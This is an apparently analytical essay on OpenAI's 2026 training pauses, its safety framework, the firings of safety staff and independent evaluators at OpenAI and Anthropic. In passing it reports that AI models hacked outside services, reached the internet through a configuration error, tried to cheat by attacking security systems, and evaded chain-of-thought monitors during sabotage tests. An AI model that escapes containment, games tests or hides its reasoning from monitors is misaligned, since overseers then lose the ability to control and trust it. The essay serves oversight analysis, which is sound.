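OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and the company didn't find out until a week later, according to Fortune (2026). It then stopped running its most advanced models in its research computing clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff reviewed this work case by case to decide what could safely resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well.

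OpenAI's announcements don't give exact dates for this pause, but the company had begun to slow down by the first week of August. Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, told a security conference that week that OpenAI was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from tests of its unreleased model Astra that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity ability, the highest danger level in its framework. It published this finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused all internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security controls. On 18 August it disclosed the two-week pause and the hold on its largest run.

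The hold ended on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). On 1 September the company confirmed that Astra was Critical, judged its safeguards good enough for release, and said it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that selected organisations received it first and that paying customers were due to follow within days. Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities.

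The second training pause came on 25 September. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that OpenAI announced it hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites during the summer. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) instead attributed the pause to a research model that had used a configuration error in September to gain limited internet access. Both incidents may have contributed. Training resumed on 1 October.

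During that pause, OpenAI also withdrew its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over security worries. Hale (2026) reported the withdrawal on 29 September in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*. BNN Bloomberg described the concern as being about the model "going rogue". OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, names GPT-6 Astra as its predecessor, which suggests that the company skipped GPT-6.1.

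### The price of slowing down

OpenAI wrote that its new security standards required "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Engineers had to isolate programs that run code written by a model, cut risky work off from the internet, and remove shared services through which one compromised program could reach others. They then had to move each research project into the new environment. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research first, and on 18 August a significant number of projects were still waiting.

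Monitoring is a continuing expense for OpenAI. Small detectors check a model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. Staff respond to serious alerts and are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing used to run the monitored models. This percentage varies a lot between kinds of work and does not apply to the company's total computing.

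Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate what the pauses cost. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that experts estimated the cost of the computing used to investigate the July attack at between $4 million and $15 million. That amount is small for a company of OpenAI's size, and it excludes the engineers' time and the postponed research.

The length of the delay is also uncertain. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might be Critical, but ordinary launch preparations would have taken some of that time. It is unclear whether OpenAI's largest run had begun before the pause. On 18 August the company described that run as planned, but on 1 September it described restarting a run that it had paused. If the run had not yet begun, engineers could have used the wait to prepare for it, which would have been less disruptive than stopping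 a run partway.

Withdrawing GPT-6.1 may have been OpenAI's most expensive decision or one of its cheapest. The company could still sell GPT-6 Astra, so it lost only what GPT-6.1's improvement over it would have earned in the seven weeks before GPT-6.2. The loss was probably modest if GPT-6.2 was nearly ready in September, but much larger if OpenAI had to redo months of training. GPT-6.2 was cheaper for developers to use and had stricter safeguards that might obstruct some legitimate security research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026).

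### Required, permitted or not covered

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability thresholds in each category of danger. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development as well. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
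- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has "specified" safeguards and security standards suitable for that level, which a company could do by writing a document. Another passage goes further and requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development. The framework also calls for extra safeguards on models that OpenAI only forecasts will become Critical, so the company had to act on 7 August even though it was not yet sure about Astra.

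But the framework lets OpenAI decide how long a halt should last and what would be enough to end it. Its detailed examples of safeguards are for High models, not Critical ones. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. It was still rewriting the document in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. The company therefore had to decide what safeguards a Critical model needed while it was preparing to sell one. In a single announcement on 1 September, it confirmed that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold and that the safeguards were sufficient.

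The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but leadership can act without it, and the board can reverse leadership's decision.

| Decision | What the framework asks for | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week training pause after the July incident | A review of safeguards that may not be working | Permitted |
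| Pausing Astra work that missed the new controls (7 August) | Extra safeguards during development | Required |
| Announcing the finding weeks before release (7 August) | Publication of results for major releases | Not covered |
| Holding the largest run until 28 August | Extra safeguards during development, with no minimum delay | Partly required |
| Monitoring all tool-using training for models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol or more | Monitoring as one of several acceptable safeguards | Permitted |
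| Second training pause (25 September) | Depends on the danger level of the models being trained | Permitted, possibly required |
| Withdrawing GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | No release unless safeguards are sufficient | Depends on the test results |

The first classification is debatable. Forlini connected the August pauses to OpenAI's promise to stop at the Critical threshold, but the company was slowing down before it reached its conclusion about Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the July attack, was rated only High. However, Nathan Calvin and the founder of the Midas Project thought an unreleased model involved in the attack might already have been Critical. If they were right, the framework required OpenAI to stop, and the two-week pause was a late attempt to comply.

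OpenAI's hold on the largest run went beyond the framework in one respect. The framework required safeguards because the run was for future versions of Astra, but OpenAI also wanted more evidence that its models were aligned, meaning that they behaved as intended and respected human oversight. Under the framework, alignment is only one possible defence against a model that might act harmfully by itself. A company may instead show that the model can't work independently, that monitoring would catch it, or that it has no access to anything it could damage. One of these arguments is enough if it covers every plausible route to severe harm.

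If GPT-6.1's alignment results were poor but OpenAI could have relied on monitoring, the company gave up a release that its rules allowed. But monitoring had become less reliable. OpenAI's automated monitors worked partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers asked Astra to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the company's monitors. If GPT-6.1 was similar, the framework may have left OpenAI little choice but to withhold it.

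An escape clause also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI publicly admits doing so, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and remains more protective than the rival. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its announcements in August and early September, although Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described the company as trying to regain the initiative.

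### Other reasons to pause

OpenAI told reporters in August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though it agreed that the incident had made them more urgent. This seems inconsistent with the company's own announcements. On 18 August it listed the incident first of two developments behind the slowdown, and on 1 September it said it had paused training after the incident to make its systems more secure. OpenAI may have already been planning tighter controls because of Astra, then moved faster because of the attack.

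Even if the incident caused the pause, OpenAI's staff may have been sincere, since people who care about danger should stop and investigate when a model escapes from a test. The important question is whether they would have stopped if nobody outside the company had known. The July attack can't show this, because the models had also broken into four other services, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it quiet.

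OpenAI described its two-week pause in detail only after it was over, which is some evidence that the pause was not mainly for show, since a company seeking publicity would want it from the first day. By contrast, OpenAI announced the September pause at once, under heavy criticism, and resumed training six days later, but did not disclose that it had resumed until 23 October. For three weeks the public could reasonably have believed that training was still on hold. OpenAI may have had a good reason to wait, since the same disclosure described a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's maintainers had corrected the underlying code in February, but had not yet released a version with the correction when OpenAI told them about the danger.

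Political pressure was strong in both months. KQED reported that lawmakers and technical experts were pressing AI companies to slow down. In August the Trump administration was working out how to evaluate models before their release, and a White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the government that Astra would be late. By pausing voluntarily, a company might persuade officials that they don't need the power to order a pause. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, used the August announcement to call for ways of coordinating such slowdowns between companies and countries. A company that only wanted to avoid government intervention probably wouldn't ask for this, although a coordinated slowdown would also stop rivals from overtaking OpenAI.

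Concern for its commercial reputation could have pushed OpenAI toward a pause or away from one. According to Axios, both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for expected stock market listings. Investors might reward a company for avoiding another break-in, or punish it for falling behind. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, the pause may be better evidence of the researchers' concerns than of the executives', because executives who don't share those concerns may still order a pause to keep researchers from leaving, and outsiders would see the same pause either way.

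SB 53 gave OpenAI another reason to pause work on Astra, because the law had made the company's framework binding. OpenAI was probably less worried about the law's small fines than about liability for another attack. By October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity involving its agents. California's lawsuit cannot explain any of these decisions, because it came later, on 16 November. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 the next day.

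### Anthropic's case for carrying on

On 14 August, four days before OpenAI disclosed its pause, Anthropic argued that its most capable models would not require a pause if staff followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. If so, counting pauses is a poor way to measure a company's caution, because a company that already has secure test environments doesn't have to stop work to build them. OpenAI's account partly supports this. Before the summer, OpenAI had mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest, and had not monitored all training in which models used tools. The pause therefore served partly to fix a gap that more careful preparation might have prevented.

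Anthropic's own record weakens its case. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, after someone accidentally left the models connected to the internet. The company was judging its own safeguards and had a commercial reason to find them adequate. By the end of November, it had announced its own pause.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought the August pause was a good sign. In her view, pacing means allowing enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether a company does so by choice or because it has to. A two-week pause could be ample or far too short, depending on what the company achieves in that time.

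OpenAI's tests suggest that Astra improved. The company gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and tempting chances to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests in tests designed to get around its restrictions, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. But OpenAI designed and ran these tests, and it based the first on the July incident, so Astra could have learned to avoid that known failure and could still fail in other ways.

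The security improvements were incomplete. Within weeks of the end of the hold, the research model had reached the internet. During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found flaws that its staff hadn't known about. METR and the safety group Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

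Together, these findings suggest that OpenAI ended its first pause too early, although they can't show that it knew this at the time. The company paused again when the new problem appeared. Either belief in the precaution or the scrutiny OpenAI faced in late September could explain that decision.

### How far to update

Suppose a reader starts with a probability of 0.50 that OpenAI's decisions reflect conviction, as in the earlier worked example. The figures below are rough judgements about each decision on its own.

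OpenAI's decision on 7 August to pause some work on Astra should raise her estimate only to about 0.55, because its own rules required the pause and the law backed those rules. Ignoring the threshold would have been much stronger evidence, and could have lowered her estimate below 0.30. OpenAI deserves a little extra credit for announcing the result the day after reaching it, when it could have waited for a more comfortable answer.

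The two-week pause might move her estimate to 0.60. OpenAI's framework probably did not require the pause, but the company had just suffered a serious and public failure. The hold on the largest run deserves about the same weight. OpenAI asked for more evidence of alignment than its framework required, but it also chose the standard for restarting and decided when it had met that standard.

Monitoring could eventually be better evidence than either pause, because OpenAI must keep paying for it after press attention fades and because it applied the requirement to models at Sol's level, which were not Critical. A reader might move to 0.60 now, and further if OpenAI keeps the monitoring at full strength for a year.

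The withdrawal of GPT-6.1 could justify the widest range of estimates. If the model met the framework's requirements, would have earned a lot of money and had no replacement close to completion, withdrawing it would justify an estimate of 0.70 or more. The withdrawal should barely change her estimate if the model had failed a required test or was about to become obsolete. If she doesn't know which was the case, 0.60 is reasonable.

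She shouldn't add these increases together as if they were independent. The same executives made the decisions within about two months, under pressure from many of the same critics, so one explanation may account for several of them. An overall estimate of about 0.65 seems fair. She should also count the July incident itself as a reason to begin below 0.50, since the company took a week to notice an attack by its own models.

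OpenAI's internal records could change her view much more. The framework requires the company to document reports to the Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decisions and reasoning. The generous reading would become much less plausible if the group recommended a longer hold and the leadership shortened it, and much more plausible if the leadership extended a hold that the group was ready to end.

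Dated drafts of the new security requirements could show whether OpenAI had planned them before the July attack, as its statement to reporters implies. An investigator would also want to know whether staff wrote the conditions for restarting the largest run before or after learning how the models had performed, and whether anyone granted exceptions. For GPT-6.1, the useful evidence would be records of the test results, the sales forecast and the state of GPT-6.2 on the day of the decision. Some of this evidence could emerge through California's lawsuit.

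The smaller experimental runs that were still on hold on 1 September may offer the best evidence of OpenAI's safety culture. No customers were waiting for them, and few people outside the company would have noticed if they had restarted early. If the logs show that engineers finished the security work before resuming these runs, they were careful even though it would have earned them little credit.

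## Departures, dismissals and embedded evaluators

OpenAI's logs and meeting records could settle much of the argument over its pauses, but outsiders can't read them. Outsiders can listen to former employees, and in the autumn of 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let selected evaluators look inside the companies. Former employees and these evaluators help with one of the five tests, how a company responds when someone brings bad news.

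### A resignation and a launch party

Jan Leike co-led the OpenAI team that studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and complained that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI had promised 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety research, and that summer a group of senators asked whether it still planned to keep that promise, in a letter released by Senator Schatz's office (2024). An investigator could check the complaint about computing power against the company's records of how much the team received, which makes it more useful than the complaint about culture. Leike joined Anthropic the same month, so he had some reason to favour a rival, though he could have moved there without criticising OpenAI publicly.

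In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party for GPT-4o before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. According to the reference site Longterm Wiki, a US senator's letter cited reports that staff had compressed safety testing to meet the company's self-imposed May deadline. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

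The launch party invitation told all the employees that their colleagues were expecting a launch, so a tester who then found a serious problem would have had to disappoint the whole company. Hopkins described a similar awkwardness during the congratulatory visit to the Deepwater Horizon. Companies do have to plan events in advance, though, and they can cancel a party.

Employees who wanted to criticise OpenAI after leaving also took a financial risk. Vox reported in May 2024 that people who refused to sign an agreement not to disparage the company could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign, although the shares made up most of his wealth. OpenAI dropped the policy after Vox's report and said it would not take the shares. Kokotajlo couldn't have known this when he refused, so his decision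 is unusually good evidence that his caution was sincere. We can infer very little about the views of people who signed and stayed silent.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager. A week later they published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter defending their conduct to the company's safety oversight bodies. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported further details that the three gave on social media.

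| | Reason OpenAI gave, by the employee's account | The employee's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | He was METR's technical contact for the investigation, so talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details before sharing material, and believed senior leaders supported the work |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She reported an accidental click within minutes |

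Korbak said he was given the reason for his dismissal verbally, with no details of what he had said or when, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. The three also denied leaking concerns about Astra to The Information, a technology news site. They pointed out that the leak had undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits to models that are hard to monitor.

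OpenAI said that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told NPR that the three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement quoted in Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". A research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

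Both accounts could be partly true, since a person can break a rule about information while doing honest safety work. Details of how AI agents escaped from a test could help an attacker, so staff who feared such an attack would also want those details strictly controlled. But Korbak and colleagues wrote that the investigation had no precedent and that the company was developing its policies "in real time". If so, Korbak had to use his own judgement where the rules were unclear, and he may have lost his job for doing so. The Dutch helicopter crew were in a similar position when investigators blamed them for decisions that other researchers considered signs of a mature safety culture.

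OpenAI has not published the specific violations, and it may have legal reasons not to. An investigator would want to know what the policy said on the day of each alleged breach, whether there were earlier warnings, and how the company treated people outside the safety teams who had done similar things. If, for example, a sales manager had forwarded a confidential file and kept her job, the researchers' account would be much more convincing.

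The effect on the remaining staff depends on what they believe happened. An engineer who hears that a colleague lost his job over conversations with METR, and can't find out what he did wrong, may avoid METR altogether, even if OpenAI had excellent reasons for all three dismissals. The former employees asked the company to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Writing such rules would take little effort, so a long delay would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's strong agreement. At the end of October, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats had asked the chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers at the company.

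Korbak and colleagues had also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. Instead, OpenAI signed an agreement in November with METR and three other assessors, though on narrower terms than Altman had promised.

### Resignations and private fears

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Robinson's job makes his criticism hard to dismiss, because the person who compiles a safety report has to ask many teams for evidence and learns which of them can't supply it. Karnofsky also noticed at Anthropic that collecting the information in one place exposed the weakest safeguards. But "broken"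 could describe anything from hidden test results to chaotic planning, and these faults would imply different things about whether staff cared about danger.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September with a warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face contributed to his decision, and NPR reported that his resignation caught the attention of lawmakers. Because he left partly over an event at another company, his departure is stronger evidence about his view of the whole industry than about how Anthropic's managers treated people who disagreed with them.

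Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, published a personal estimate that the risk of extinction within a decade was above 10 per cent. He judged the company's current models to be low-risk, and he stayed at Anthropic. Few employers would want a senior employee to publish such an estimate about their industry, so this suggests that Anthropic's staff can voice great alarm about AI in general. An engineer who called a particular launch reckless would test the company's tolerance much more.

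*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reported that many current employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, these models had been hard to contain or control. Some insiders thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

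Six days after the article appeared, Anthropic announced its pause in general releases. The company must have been discussing the pause before then, so the article probably didn't cause it, but the sequence is what we would expect if leaders had listened to worried staff or if they feared more leaks. The employees may have talked to a journalist because they had given up on internal channels, as some nuclear plant staff seem to have done, or because they wanted the public to know about a danger that their managers already accepted.

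### Who speaks and who stays silent

People who resign in protest tend to be more worried than their colleagues, and they need savings or another job, so they are not a random sample of a company's staff. Journalists are also much more likely to report a resignation that comes with a warning about extinction than one with a polite farewell. Employees who stay have shares, friendships and visas to think about, and some believe they can do more good from inside. Coxon and Hubinger both took the risk of extinction seriously but made opposite choices about whether to stay.

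Silence is just as hard to interpret. In a hypothetical example, two companies each employ 1,000 people. At the first, 400 are seriously worried, but only 4 speak out because the rest fear the consequences. At the second, 100 are worried and 20 speak out. Counting critics would suggest that the second company has the bigger problem, although the first has four times as many worried employees and treats them worse.

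Open disagreement can therefore be a sign of a healthy culture, as it was at Intel, and a company that nobody criticises may have the uniformity that Willmott feared. An outsider can learn more from what happens to critics afterwards. If people who objected to a launch are still at the company two years later, and some have been promoted, other employees will have noticed that they can object and keep their jobs.

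Dissent is also less informative when leaders join in. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for the ability to slow the development of the most advanced AI. Korbak and colleagues count 394 signatories from OpenAI. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they included the company's chief scientist, chief research officer and head of safety, and that OpenAI issued a supportive statement. An engineer who signed after them took almost no risk. The letter may still have been useful, because it made the worry common knowledge among the staff.

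Resignations can change a company's safety culture as well as reveal it. If the most cautious tenth of a safety team leaves, the rest will be less cautious on average, and their managers will face fewer objections. Newcomers will learn the team's norms from those who stayed.

Leaders' replies to outside critics also give some indication of how they take bad news. In October Nathan Calvin of Encode published a list of Anthropic's actions that he thought conflicted with its stated concern for safety. One was a letter telling Congress that the company's models had hacked outsiders because of a "misconfiguration" rather than misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei replied at length, thanked Calvin and agreed that Anthropic could have handled this and two other matters better. Amodei defended the rest of the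 company's record by listing commercially costly precautions, such as strict biological safeguards.

Mowshowitz thought the reply was admirable and called Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. The exchange is better evidence of Amodei's candour than of how Anthropic treats its own staff, because Calvin doesn't work there and the company couldn't penalise him as it could an employee.

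### Whistleblowing policies and records

A written policy can protect employees who report danger, provided they trust it. Three indicators in the Future of Life Institute's index cover whether a company publishes its whistleblowing policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. These indicators made up most of the governance category, in which Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D−, while xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades are an imperfect guide to whistleblowing because the category also covers each company's legal structure and mission. They also predate the dismissals at OpenAI.

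The index's reviewers considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but found that the company had undermined it by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and otherwise suppressing dissent. In the best-known case, Meta obtained an arbitration order in March 2025 that stopped a former policy director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting a memoir critical of the company. Her complaints were mostly about social media rather than AI. Still, an AI researcher at Meta who knew about both the policy and the memoir case would probably consider the case a better guide to what would happen to her if she spoke out. Because the index separates policy from record, it can capture this policy–practice decoupling, which grading the policy alone would miss.

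Like a good policy, a lack of reported incidents can be weak evidence of safety. The index found no clear channel for whistleblowers at the Chinese company Z.ai, and called this a weakness even though nobody had reported an incident there. Without a channel, employees who notice a danger may have no safe way to report it. A company that received forty internal reports last year and could show how it responded to each would deserve more confidence than one that received none.

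California's SB 53 now forbids companies from retaliating against employees responsible for managing severe risks who report a serious danger to the authorities, or to people inside the company with the power to act. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These rules might not have helped Korbak, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI. As companies rely more on private evaluators, the most important conversations may fall outside the legal definition of whistleblowing.

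### METR inside Anthropic

An evaluator who works inside a company can check former employees' allegations against its records. METR had reviewed Anthropic's reports for some time before it received this kind of access, and its findings became more interesting as it saw more.

In one review, published in May 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found that the company's evidence did not support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff that had a small sample and coarse answer options. It had also counted one missing answer as a "no", an error that happened to favour the company. METR was reassured instead by evidence that came out after the model's release, including the results of its own tests. It published its original review along with an updated one because it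 expected Anthropic to revise the public report, which a company that blamed its reviewers for the criticism would have been less likely to do.

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) dealt with the danger that Anthropic's models might pursue goals of their own. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the company's August report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training and doubted its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

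Anthropic had the right to veto this review or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. A harsh review that a company could have blocked but didn't is good evidence that the company can tolerate criticism. But the right of veto makes published reviews as a whole less informative, because outsiders can't be sure they would hear about a blocked one.

By then Anthropic had announced better terms. On 15 October, it said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff had begun to receive access similar to an employee's, and compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the bank. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and a workspace. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto what they publish,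 as Boero stressed in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Its other evaluators, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

The first results appeared on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already. Karnofsky had said that staff felt pressure to make this kind of judgement in the company's favour. Dropping the general promise to pause was supposed to ease that pressure, yet five months after the rewrite Anthropic was still reading ambiguous evidence more favourably than METR did. Honest disagreement remains a good explanation,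 since METR did not claim that the threshold had definitely been crossed.

A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, looked at how much AI was speeding up the company's research. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before, although Amodei had been calling for a slowdown. The headline must have been unwelcome to Anthropic, but the company's terms with METR allowed the finding to be published.

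METR could not publish most of the evidence behind the finding. Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could accelerate other developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also reported that much of the undisclosed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can't check how METR interpreted this evidence, so they have to trust its judgement.

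### Objections to METR as an inspector

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is not independent enough, has too few staff, and holds no power that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would generally have to withdraw, and Gyges thinks the same standard would exclude many METR employees.

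Anthropic's criteria for independence concern money and operations. Evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. These conditions are important, but they don't address friendship, which Karnofsky had named as an obstacle to outside review. Friendship may also make an evaluator better informed, because people are franker with someone they know. METR's published conclusions show little sign of leniency so far. Gyges's point about power is harder to answer, because if Anthropic ended the arrangement after a damaging report, METR could protest in public but would lose its desks, laptops and access to the evidence.

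Ajeya Cotra, a writer on AI risk, raises a more basic problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Auditors check claims against a standard, but companies don't yet make structured claims about loss of control that anyone could clearly verify or falsify. Researchers also lack settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. A model might do well on alignment tests only because it learned in training to pass them. An honest evaluator with full access could therefore confirm that a company had kept all its promises without knowing whether the model was safe. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face similarly said, according to EconoTimes, that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

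### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research examine internal records after the July attack, and Korbak and colleagues called this work one of their proudest achievements. Others thought the investigation too limited. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) released a letter citing reports that OpenAI might have restricted the audit and that the agents' operation was broader than the company had acknowledged. The evaluators called their own investigation brief. In October, Roose and Newton (2026) interviewed Korbak and Balesni for *Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well*. The two researchers repeated their claim that OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

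On 12 September Altman promised that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving evaluators the kind of access an employee has. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. Each works within an agreed scope. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), they publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

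Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and thought their investigations would be valuable, but argued that the arrangement falls short of Altman's September pledge. OpenAI described the arrangement as fulfilling an accord that several companies had signed with the White House and did not mention the pledge, which Mowshowitz took as a sign that the company was backing away from it. The word "first" in the announcement's title leaves open the possibility that OpenAI will do more.

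The agreed scope can limit what an assessor finds. An assessor with permission to study how well monitoring works may never see the emails in which managers discussed whether to delay a launch. A company that wanted to hide something could give generous access to everything else, but a company that wanted to learn quickly from four specialised organisations might also choose narrow projects. Readers therefore can't tell from the design of this phase which motive applies. Delays can also matter, because a warning about a model is much less useful after its release.

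### Resident inspectors and the corrosion at Davis-Besse

Nuclear plants have had on-site inspectors for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps at least two resident inspectors at each plant and reassigns them after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. The plant must give them an office and let them go almost anywhere. Its staff may not announce an inspector's arrival unless the inspector asks them to, a rule that would have prevented the nurse from warning her colleagues that auditors were on the ward.

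| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI | Resident inspectors at nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of access | The company's permission | The company's permission | Federal law |
| Scope | Similar to an employee's | Agreed with each assessor | The whole plant |
| Company's power over publication | Narrow redactions, no veto | Redactions and requests for delay | None over the findings |
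| Power to halt work | None | None | The NRC can order a shutdown |

Even with these powers, the NRC missed one of the most dangerous faults in American nuclear history. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a large cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracks and eaten away more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, not designed to hold the pressure, had prevented a serious loss of coolant.

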